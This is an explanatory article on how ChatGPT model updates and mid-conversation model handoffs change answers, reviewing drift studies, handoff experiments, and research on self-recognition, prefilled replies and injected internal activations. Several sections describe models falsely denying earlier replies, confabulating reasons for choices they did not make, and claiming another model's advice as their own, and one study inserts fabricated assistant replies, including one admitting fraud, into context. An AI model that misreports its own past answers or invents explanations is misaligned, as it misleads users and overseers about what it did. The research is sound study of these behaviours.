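| March 16 | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| May 28 | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant |
| August 6 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October 7 | GPT-6 Sol |
| November 23 | GPT-6.2 |

These nine changes span 305 days, with eight gaps between them that average 38 days. If a user stops writing at a random moment in this period and returns *d* days later, the chance that at least one change has happened is

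$$P(d)=\frac{1}{305}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\min(g_i,d)$$

where *g*ᵢ is the length of each gap in days. For a pause of one day the chance is about 3%, for a week 18%, and for 30 days 64%. The longest gap was 70 days, so any longer pause within the period must have included a change.

An update is therefore unlikely to be the reason ChatGPT contradicts itself within an afternoon, but it is quite likely to be the cause of a new tone in a chat reopened after two months. The update may not have changed the substance of the answers, because several of these updates dealt mainly with style.

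### Measuring drift under one name

The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They sent both versions of each model the same questions through OpenAI's API and scored the answers. Both models are now obsolete, but the study is still a useful example of how to measure drift and how easily a test can mislead.

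In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Many readers took these figures as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

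Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Suppose a model ignores the number and says "prime" with probability *y*, and a share π of the numbers really are prime. Its expected accuracy is then

$$\pi y+(1-\pi)(1-y)$$

When every number in the test is prime, π is 1 and the accuracy is *y*, the share of numbers the model calls prime. The test therefore can't distinguish mathematical skill from a habit of saying "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. On their evidence, GPT-4's usual guess had changed between versions, without any loss of ability.

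They also criticised the programming test for not checking whether the code itself was correct. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as delivered.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers to the test in a revised edition in October 2023. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June figure is about what guessing would produce on a balanced test. The March figure is too high to fit well with the critics' finding that the model nearly always said "prime". Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. This was a real change in behaviour that made answers worse for anyone who used that prompt, but another prompt might have restored the earlier performance.

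If the tenant asks the same question in March and June and gets opposite answers, she has the same problem whether the model lost an ability or acquired a new habit. A person in an ordinary chat therefore has less reason to care about the distinction, except when deciding what to do about the contradiction. Asking the model to work through the lease clause by clause can help if a habit changed, but not if the model lost an ability.

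OpenAI reported that, in its own comparison for the August 2026 change, responses with at least one factual error on financial, medical and legal questions were 68% less common with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder noted that nobody had independently verified the figures. If they are right, some changed answers are corrections. For example, if a hypothetical 20% of the older model's answers contained an error, the newer model's share would be 6.4%, so at least 13.6% of the questions would have gone from a faulty answer to one without factual errors. A user who repeats an old question could therefore get a contradictory answer because the model has improved.

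### Dated snapshots for developers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI had kept both available to developers as dated snapshots. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with its release date in the name. A developer who requests it by that name gets the same version until the provider shuts it down. A name that ends in "latest" points to whichever version is newest. In March 2025, OpenAI released its improved GPT-4o in ChatGPT and gave it to developers at once as "chatgpt-4o-latest", but planned to bring the improvements to a dated model some weeks later.

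ChatGPT's "Latest" option works like the developers' "latest" name. Choosing "GPT-5.6 Sol" from the menu is more stable but isn't the same as using a snapshot, since OpenAI updated that model in August without changing its name. Developers also tend to keep access to old models for longer. They could still use GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had removed both from ChatGPT.

Staying on a fixed version creates work for the user. According to the iXBT article, people who had specified GPT-5.5 in Codex had to check their saved settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts before it disappeared in October, whereas ordinary ChatGPT users moved automatically. A company has staff to do this work and can test the successor before switching. Most chat users probably wouldn't want to do it, and OpenAI has little incentive to run many old versions for the few who would.

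With a snapshot, the tenant would know that the same weights produced both of her answers. She still couldn't rule out random variation or a server fault like Anthropic's.

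## What happens when one model continues another's conversation

When a router, safety check, usage limit or update changes the model partway through a conversation, the new model's answers can be worse or better than if it had written all the replies itself. Several experiments published in 2026 measured the difference.

### Nine models in every pairing

Khraishi and colleagues at the bank NatWest tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba in every possible pairing. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. Of the 81 combinations, 72 were handoffs between different models and nine were baselines in which a single model wrote every reply. The researchers ran 200 conversations per combination on each of two benchmarks.

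In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a short passage, and the later questions often depend on the earlier ones. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the last answer and a reference answer. Multi-IF has three turns, each adding requirements that software can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A conversation succeeds only if the response at turn 3 meets the requirements from all three turns.

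If *A* is the predecessor, *B* the successor and *s*(*e*) the score on conversation *e*, the switch effect is

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\bigl[s_{A\to B}(e)-s_{B\to B}(e)\bigr]$$

This is the average score of the successor, model *B*, after another model's history minus its average score after its own history. *B* writes the final reply in both cases, so a negative value means the other model's history made *B* do worse.

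The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 16 of the 72 handoffs on CoQA and for 18 of the 72 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four in each set. Nine of the 16 effects on CoQA and 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF were improvements. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with an asterisk where the interval excludes zero.

| Predecessor | Successor | CoQA | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
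| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.3 | −7.6* |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.2 | −6.1* |
| GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −4.5* | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | +0.4 | +5.1* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | +4.2* | +8.6* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +1.0 | +13.1* |

The table includes the largest effects in each direction on both benchmarks. It also shows that a handoff can hurt performance on one task but not on another.

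Switching between models from the same company can still change the quality of replies. On CoQA, the six handoffs among GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 had effects between −0.5 and +1.3 points, and Khraishi and colleagues suggest that shared conventions make these switches smoother. But on Multi-IF, the effects of the same six handoffs ranged from −4.5 to +10.6 points. A switch between ChatGPT models could therefore affect how well the next reply follows the user's earlier instructions.

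A user would notice more than the switch effect, because the two models also differ in ability. If *s̄* is an average score, the total change is

$$\bar s_{A\to B}-\bar s_{A\to A}=(\bar s_{B\to B}-\bar s_{A\to A})+\Delta_{A\to B}$$

On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano succeeded in 33.3% of conversations on its own but in 46.5% when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same rate as Sonnet on its own. The better history made up for the whole 13-point gap between the models. A weaker model's history can likewise reduce the gain from an upgrade. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 42.9% of conversations on its own but in only 35.4% when it took over from nano, so the switch gained about 2 points over nano alone instead of almost 10.

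### Why some handoffs help

Khraishi and colleagues found that they could predict much of a handoff's effect from two numbers, one for each model. Their additive model is

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mu+\alpha_A+\beta_B+\varepsilon_{A,B}$$

Here μ is the average effect of the handoffs. The predecessor's influence, α, measures how much its histories tend to help or harm whichever model comes next. The successor's susceptibility, β, measures how much it tends to gain or lose from other models' histories. Both are relative to the average of the nine models, and ε is the part of a pair's effect that the other terms don't account for.

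Take the handoff from GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 on Multi-IF. Fitting the equation to the published effects gives an average of +2.0 points, an influence of −2.6 for nano and a susceptibility of −4.0 for Haiku. The prediction is therefore

$$2.0-2.6-4.0=-4.6$$

The observed effect was −7.6, so 3.0 points of the loss are specific to this pair. When the statistical model predicted each handoff's effect from the others, it explained 70% of the variance across all pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

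The fit also helps explain the improvements. GPT-5-nano, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the three lowest Multi-IF scores on their own and gained the most from other models' histories, with GPT-5-nano gaining about ten points on average. A weak model can follow the example of a stronger predecessor's replies, which meet the user's requirements. Khraishi and colleagues note that the Multi-IF score also reflects how well the predecessor met the early requirements, so part of the gain is credit for the predecessor's work.

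These gains may be somewhat exaggerated because all eight effects for a given successor use the same baseline run. If the successor happened to do badly in that run, every other history would look helpful.

The quality of the history can't fully explain the results, because on CoQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse after all eight other models, including three that scored higher than DeepSeek on their own. The passage was still in the transcript, so DeepSeek could have checked it again. Khraishi and colleagues think that successors sometimes treat earlier answers, such as whom "she" refers to, as settled instead of returning to the source. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, a successor in the tenant's chat might repeat the firm "no" from turn 2 even though the lease clause gives it reason to reconsider.

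How well a model took over depended on the task. Haiku's susceptibility was +1.8 points on CoQA but negative on Multi-IF, and across the nine models the correlation between the two benchmarks was only about 0.2. The predecessor's influence was more stable, with a correlation of about 0.6, so a model that leaves a helpful history on one task is fairly likely to do so on another.

### Coding tasks that change hands midway

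In a real chat, a successor may write many replies after the handoff. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied longer continuations with coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over dozens of steps. The agents worked on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, which uses automatic tests to check whether the final code works.

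The researchers paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, in each case a cheaper, weaker model with a stronger one from the same company. They switched between the paired models in both directions and at seven points, for a total of 58,000 runs. The edited files always stayed in place, but the successor received either the complete history, a summary written by the predecessor, a summary it wrote itself, or no history.

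To compare the results, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the quality gap between the two models each method recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=100\times\frac{R-R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}}-R_{\text{weak}}}$$

*R* is the share of problems solved after the handoff, and the other two terms are the shares that each model solves alone. On the problems where the chat switched from the weak model to the strong one, Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone solved 79.2%. Opus solved 69.2% when it continued from Haiku's full history, recovering a little under half of the gap between the two models. The table gives the averages over the seven switch points.

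| What the successor received | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the predecessor | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the successor | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No history, edits kept | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

When a strong model took over from a weak one, it did better without the weak model's record of its attempts. Removing that history raised the share of problems solved by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). When a weak model took over from a strong one, removing the history lowered the share by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 points for GPT. The files were the same with and without the history, so the difference came from the text of the history.

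Strong successors also recovered less when they took over later. Opus recovered 57% of the gap with the full history in the earlier switches and 39% in the later ones. Sol recovered 44% in the earlier switches and 30% in the later ones.

With the Claude pair, having Opus continue from Haiku's full history cost $1.61 per problem on average. Discarding Haiku's work and running Opus from the beginning cost $0.90, including Haiku's attempt, and solved ten percentage points more of the problems. This suggests that someone who wants to move a muddled chat to a stronger model might do better to start a new chat and restate the problem. But the coding tasks in this comparison came with a complete description at the start, while a chat user would have to collect the relevant facts herself.

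### Requests that arrive in pieces

Ganz and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary chat. They took 535 tasks from the Lost in Conversation collection, which splits each request into three to twelve pieces. The user gives one piece per turn, the model replies each time, and only the final reply counts. The tasks cover programming, database queries, software tool calls, mathematics and descriptions of data. The successor received the full visible conversation without any hidden reasoning, and with no indication that the model had changed.

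Strong successors did much better here than in the coding experiment. With Claude, switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the quality gap on average, while switching from Opus to Haiku recovered 31%. Averaging the published scores over the five kinds of task gives about 62 for Haiku alone, 77 for Opus alone, 74 after a switch to Opus and 67 after a switch to Haiku.

The main reason is when the models receive the information. In the coding experiment, the weak model had the whole problem from the start and could commit to a wrong approach. In the split requests, neither model has all the information until the last turn, so the successor is the first that can solve the complete task, and it is better for the successor to be the strong model.

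Earlier replies still matter when they contain work that the user wants to keep. In programming tasks, Haiku alone scored 65 and Opus alone scored 92. The score was 80 when Opus wrote only the last reply after Haiku had written the others, and 85 when the roles were reversed. On database queries, however, the score was higher when Opus wrote the final reply (67) than when Haiku did (55). The tenant's letter probably resembles the programming tasks, because a later model would revise an existing draft, whereas the answer to a new legal question would depend more on which model gives it.

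The GPT results were less consistent because Luna and Sol were closer in ability, and Luna beat Sol on database queries. Where the gap was large enough to calculate a recovery rate, a switch to Sol recovered at least 74% of it at every switch point. A switch to Luna recovered between 50% and 110% of the gap in programming but almost nothing in descriptions of data, unless Luna took over at the last turn.

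### How habits pass from one model to another

A handoff can change a model's way of working as well as its score. In Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, agents did a series of related tasks, such as buying several products within one budget or planning a trip, and changed models between tasks. The researchers measured habits such as how many words an agent put into a product search and how often it mentioned checking its work. They then calculated how far each habit moved towards the predecessor's:

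$$\pi=\frac{v_{\text{after}}-v_{\text{successor}}}{v_{\text{predecessor}}-v_{\text{successor}}}$$

The two values in the denominator come from runs in which each model worked alone. As an invented example, suppose the predecessor writes ten-word searches and the successor normally writes four-word searches, but the successor writes seven-word searches after the handoff. Then π is 0.5, because the successor has moved halfway toward the predecessor's search length.

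Models that took over a conversation often became much more like the model before them. When the larger of two Qwen models continued a shopping task from the smaller one's history, it mentioned the budget and its own checks almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The smaller model, in turn, improved when it continued from the larger one's history. It wrote a more detailed product search and bought the right item, whereas with its own history it searched in a few words and bought the wrong one.

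Bad outcomes in the earlier tasks can't fully explain these shifts. When Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only runs in which both histories had the same pattern of successes and failures, the successor still tended to do worse after a weaker model and better after a stronger one. They caution that they haven't proved that the copied habits caused the change in performance.

If models copy tone in chat as they copy search habits here, the new model may sound more like the old one than it would in a new conversation, making some switches harder for users to notice. Copying could also preserve faults from the old model that the new one wouldn't have introduced by itself.

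A model's own earlier replies can have similar effects, which matters for interpreting all these experiments. Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) took conversations in which one model had written every reply, replaced its earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the last reply again. On pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 51% of the failures into passes but 15% of the passes into failures. The average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points, and for DeepSeek V3.2 it fell by 14.9.

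The switch effect compares how well the successor does after another model's replies with how well it does after its own. Either history may contain mistakes, so when Khraishi and colleagues find that another model's history helps, part of the reason may be that the successor's own history would have harmed it. The effect doesn't measure how well the successor would do without any earlier replies.

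### Evidence from open-ended chat

Software can check whether a program runs or a reply contains a keyword, but most chat replies can't be checked this way. None of the handoff experiments above scored tone or recorded whether the second model denied or misdescribed what the first had written. They also covered few models. Ganz and colleagues used two pairs of models, and Khraishi and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 or earlier at low reasoning effort.

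The closest test in open conversation comes from role-playing, where a chatbot plays a character. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and wrote a better and a worse version of the character's replies, keeping the user's messages and the plot the same. Four models then continued the conversations from different points, and another model rated the quality of the results. Compared with the original replies, the better ones raised the average rating by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13.

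As in the other experiments, better histories led to better continuations. However, the effects are small and come from only five conversations. Zhu and colleagues also used edited replies rather than another chatbot's unedited replies, so the experiment tests the effect of the history's quality more than that of a change of author.

A larger set of real chats gives a better idea of how often old replies cause trouble. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had four models continue logged conversations from two public collections. The logged replies came from whichever chatbot the user had been talking to, so most continuations were in effect handoffs, although the researchers didn't present them that way.

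In a sample of 150 conversations, an automated judge found that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies contained something unwanted carried over from an earlier reply. Most often, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. It also repeated faulty code and false claims. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found any of the problems they retested, so length alone wasn't the cause.

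A handoff should matter least for self-contained messages, which a model could answer without the earlier conversation. Huang and colleagues put 36.4% of users' follow-up messages in this category. No model, however, can answer the tenant's "Why did you tell me that?" without the earlier reply.

### Testing a handoff before users meet it

Khraishi and colleagues propose that an operator replay old conversations through a new model before switching to it. The operator would keep the old model's replies, have the new model write the next one, and compare it with the reply the new model writes when the earlier replies are its own. Their experiment is a test of this kind, but they haven't shown that using the results would prevent bad handoffs in practice.

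The operator would need many conversations to find small effects. With 200 per pair, the smallest effect that Khraishi and colleagues could confirm on Multi-IF was 5.1 points. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so confirming an effect half as large would take about 800 conversations per pair, and a one-point effect would take about 5,000. A large provider has enough chats for this, but it would need a way to score open-ended replies.

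The additive model could reduce the number of handoffs the operator has to test. Twenty models have 380 possible handoffs, but the equation has only 39 independent numbers to estimate. The operator could test a selection of pairs, predict the rest and examine the riskiest ones more closely. It would have to repeat this for each kind of task, because a model's susceptibility on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its susceptibility on another.

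Replays also leave out how the user would have reacted to different answers. If a new model had given different advice at turn 2, the tenant might never have asked her question at turn 5. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own replays, which keep the user's messages fixed.

### Telling the successor, or shortening the history

In the one direct test, a simple handoff note had only a small effect. When Ganz and colleagues switched from Haiku to Opus, they told Opus in a message that a previous agent had done the earlier work with a different model. Opus then solved 70.5% of the problems, up from 69.3% without the note. They give no margin of error for this difference, but for similar comparisons it was about 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance.

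The note might still help in chat, where the aim is often to explain an earlier answer correctly. It gives the model the information it needs to avoid claiming another model's advice as its own. The coding test didn't measure this.

Recording which model wrote each turn is more useful if the operator acts on the record. Choi and colleagues' method, DASH, leaves the history unchanged when a weaker model takes over. When a stronger model takes over, DASH summarises the weaker model's work but keeps the stronger model's earlier work word for word. They compared it with summarising the whole history whenever a stronger model takes over. In 16 settings with repeated switches, DASH did better in 11, worse in four and equally well in one. The gains were usually modest, and they depend on knowing which model wrote each turn.

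Summaries also work best when the switch is to a stronger model. When Choi and colleagues moved tasks from a small Qwen model to a larger one, the larger model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. In the opposite direction, summaries cut the smaller model's rate from 28.6% to 14.7%. Ganz and colleagues found that a summary written by Haiku helped Opus take over. For the GPT pair, the benefit of a summary was too small to distinguish from chance.

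Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as the full history did. They didn't separate switches to stronger models from switches to weaker ones. Their judge rated only the next reply, not whether the summaries kept the reasons for earlier advice.

Removing only the reasoning did just as much harm when a weaker model took over. When Choi and colleagues deleted the reasoning but kept the actions and answers, the smaller Qwen model's completion rate fell from 28.6% to 12.5%. They used models with openly readable reasoning, so the result may not hold for Claude or ChatGPT. But it suggests a drawback to Anthropic's restriction on passing reasoning to weaker models, since the weaker model was the one that needed it in these experiments.

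## Why a later model may disown, adopt or wrongly explain earlier answers

A handoff can also affect what a chatbot says about its earlier answers. At turn 5, the tenant asks "Why did you tell me that?" about the firm "no" from turn 2. The chatbot might defend the advice, correct it, deny having given it, or invent a reason for it. Its response depends largely on what is in the model's input.

### Turn 5 under four conditions

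If the same model answers under the same instructions, it rereads the transcript and rebuilds much the same internal state as before. A newer model may still have its hidden reasoning from turn 2, so it can report the distinction between wear and damage that led to the "no". An older one has only the visible words and must work out a reason afterwards. Either will usually defend the advice, but should correct it if the lease clause the tenant pasted in at turn 3, after getting the advice, makes her pay for repainting.

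A new model given the full transcript receives the question, the "no", the lease clause and the letter, but not its predecessor's reasons for saying no or any sign that a different model said it. If the new model would give the same advice, it will probably generate its own reasons and present them as the original ones. If it would give different advice, it may correct the earlier answer in the first person, as if it had changed its mind.

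In the third condition, turn 2 has dropped out of the new model's smaller context window. The letter from turn 4 still demands the whole deposit, so the model may take "that" to mean the letter and explain it. If the tenant quotes the original advice, the model may deny having given it, as can happen after a downgrade.

The fourth condition keeps the model but changes the system prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to avoid firm legal conclusions. The model can read turn 2 but not the old instructions, so it can't tell that they have changed. The new prompt, which comes before the conversation in the input, also affects how the model reads the earlier turns. The tenant will probably get a softer version of the advice, perhaps with an apology for having been too definite.

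The ratings in the table are inferences from the experiments described below, not measured rates.

| Condition | Defends | Corrects | Denies | Invents a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Likely | If the lease calls for it | Rare | Likely if its reasoning is gone |
| New model, full transcript | Likely | If it would have answered differently | Rare unless the user asks who wrote the answer | Likely |
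| New model, turn 2 missing | Only if the letter reveals the advice | Possible | Likely if the user quotes turn 2 | Likely |
| Same model, new system prompt | If the instructions allow it | Likely to soften the advice | Rare in an ordinary chat | Likely if its reasoning is gone |

### Why the successor sees the question differently

Developers train each model on text collected up to a cut-off date. If a legislature changed the rules on deposits between two models' cut-offs, the newer model may correct a "no" that was accurate under the old law. A downgrade or safety switch can also move a chat to an older model, which may not have the new law in its training data and, unless it searches the web, could "correct" advice that was right.

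Models also differ in caution and tone. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, traces a chatbot's persona to the developer's choices of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and published specifications. A later model with stricter rules on legal advice might refer the tenant to a lawyer at turn 5. She could easily take this as a retraction, although the referral doesn't address whether the "no" was right.

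The missing reasoning matters most for her question of why the chatbot said no. An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how a model can explain a choice without access to its cause. The models played a game about a secret choice. When the researchers put a choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand, the model later gave that reason in its explanation. In another version, random sampling picked the choice, and the researchers then added it to the history. The model's later preference matched the sampled choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported that choice.

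A model without the reasoning from turn 2 could therefore probably explain a "yes" as fluently as a "no", whichever is in the transcript. This is an inference, because the experiment used a game and didn't change models. Even without a switch, a model can invent a reason when it no longer has its earlier reasoning.

The transcript also presents the predecessor's words as the successor's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model shown an earlier answer and asked to decide again tended to stick with the answer if it took it for its own, but not if it was told that a different model of similar size had given it. Chat products don't normally tell the successor that another model wrote the earlier answers, so the label "assistant" may make it too likely to stick with advice it didn't write. The label probably has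 less effect when another model wrote the words, because *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that models favour their own fresh output much more than other models' output.

### Disagreeing with an answer and denying it

After a handoff, "I would not say that" can be a true description of how the successor would answer, because it may have reached a different conclusion from the same facts. But "I did not say that" is a claim about the conversation, which the tenant can check by scrolling up. If she finds the "no" under the chatbot's name, the denial is false for her purposes. A successor that told her "another model wrote that" would be right, but it would be guessing unless the operator had told it about the switch.

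A justified correction revises the earlier answer without misreporting it. For example, the chatbot might tell the tenant that its earlier "no" was too firm because her lease requires repainting after three years. If it instead claimed to have said "it depends" all along, that would be a false denial. One reply can combine sound new advice with a false account of the old advice. The tenant should then follow the new advice if the lease supports it, but rely on the transcript for what the chatbot said before.

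A model's wording can blur the difference between saying it wouldn't give an answer and denying that it gave one. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a conversation in which the assistant cheerfully admits to fraud. When they asked it to continue, it refused and described the earlier replies as "not things I would actually say". Literally, this describes what Opus would say, but most users would take it as a denial that Opus had written those replies.

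The study, co-written by several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, also measured disagreement and denial separately. The researchers collected 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model prefers independent games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions on which it chose the same side in all seven rewordings. They inserted an earlier assistant reply that took the opposite side, asked the model for a final answer, and then asked whether anyone had tampered with its earlier replies.

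Opus 4.5 flagged about 9% of these inserted replies and none of its genuine ones. The table divides the inserted-reply cases by what Opus did and what it said about authorship. The 28% and 4% are published figures, and the other two follow from the 9%.

| | Kept to the inserted answer | Moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed all earlier replies as its own | 63% | 28% |
| Said that someone had inserted text | 4% | 5% |

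Opus moved away from the inserted answer in about a third of cases, and in most of those it still claimed to have written the reply it was contradicting. If a later model behaves this way in the tenant's chat, it is more likely to give her different advice at turn 5 than to deny writing the answer at turn 2. But these questions were about taste, and a model may be more or less likely to change a legal conclusion than a preference for independent games.

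### Whether models recognise their own text

A model that could recognise its own writing could accurately deny having written another model's words. Early studies disagreed about whether models can do this. According to the review of earlier work in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models, including the small Llama 2 7B chat model, could pick out summaries they had written. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text, but the base version, which hadn't had the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, hardly could. They also found a direction in the chat model's internal activity that they could use to make it claim or disclaim a text.

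In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had models write "security questions", like those a bank uses to identify a customer, and then tested whether each model could pick out its own answer from several. None of the ten did so consistently. The models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best, and they often agreed on which model's answers were best.

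*Know Thyself?* (2025) also found that models were poor at recognizing their own writing. When asked whether they had written a given text, most of the ten models rarely said yes, and most scored below the 90% baseline, which a model could reach by always answering no if it had written one text in ten. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

In these studies, the model usually judged a text presented to it as material. After a handoff, the predecessor's text is already in the successor's own turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this arrangement with complete chats on everyday topics, such as a hobbyist asking for gardening advice. Some came from the tested model and some from others. At the end, they asked the model whether the earlier messages were its own. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy,

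$$\tfrac12\bigl[P(\text{"me"}\mid\text{own text})+P(\text{"not me"}\mid\text{another's text})\bigr]$$

which gives 50% both to a model that guesses and to one that always gives the same answer. The table compares a question that mentions the possibility of inserted messages with one that only asks whether the model wrote every word.

| Model | Question mentions insertion | Question doesn't mention it |
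|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 51.2% |

Only GPT-5.2 did well, and only when the question suggested that the messages might not be its own. The tests of Claude models left out chats by other Claude models, so the table doesn't cover a switch from Fable to Opus. Such a switch might be harder to detect, because models from one company may write alike.

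Models did better in some other settings, but often by using clues that had little to do with authorship. Opus 4.6 reached 86% on long coding tasks when the question was detailed, but with other wordings it disowned nearly all the coding work, including most of its own successful runs. These false denials came from a model that hadn't changed, although the researchers had prompted them by asking about authorship. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in another model's messages. A chat product that converts messages from one provider's format to another's could leave similar traces.

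Style was another clue for Claude models. In the either-or test, the tested model wrote the inserted replies itself, as instructed. When another model reworded the insertions, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but didn't change for Gemini 3 Flash. If the effect on whole replies is close to the average across all types of insertion, Opus 4.5 would flag roughly 30% of reworded replies instead of 9%. The rewording had almost no effect on whether models moved away from the inserted answer. A later model might therefore notice an unfamiliar style and still agree with the advice.

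A model can also react to another model's text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token while they processed different replies. Their measure was entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

where *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with about 70 billion parameters and nearly zero for those with about 2 billion. A successor may thus be a little less certain how to continue after a handoff, even if it never mentions the change. The models in this test were well behind those in current chat products, and the prompts were simple.

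### Words placed in Claude's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested what a model relies on when it disowns an answer. Jack Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident.

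The models could have reached that verdict by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" an unlikely answer. Or they could have drawn on their internal state from just before the answer, which might contain a trace of the word they had planned. To find out, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" and added it to the model's activity before the forced word. Although the visible text stayed the same, Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind.

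He repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge how often the tested model called the word accidental. The model did so significantly less often when he added the matching pattern in a certain range of its layers than when he added no pattern or the pattern for an unrelated word. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer. Adding the matching pattern only during the follow-up question didn't have a similar effect, so the model's state before the answer mattered.

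Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in disavowals, and many of the others showed a smaller one. In a related experiment, he asked models whether they noticed an added pattern. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. In 100 trials without an added pattern, none of the released models reported one. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. He cautions that he used few prompt wordings, that models never meet such a situation in training, and that the added patterns may carry meanings besides the intended word.

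G. and Lindsey found a similar dependence on earlier states in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone had written that opening for it, and the model gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 across five subjects. When they replaced the cached keys and values for the user's message with those from a message asking about haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model seemed to compare the answer with a plan it had stored while reading the question. The model's lower entropy on its own text relied on a different mechanism, which may help explain why a model can react to foreign text without reporting it.

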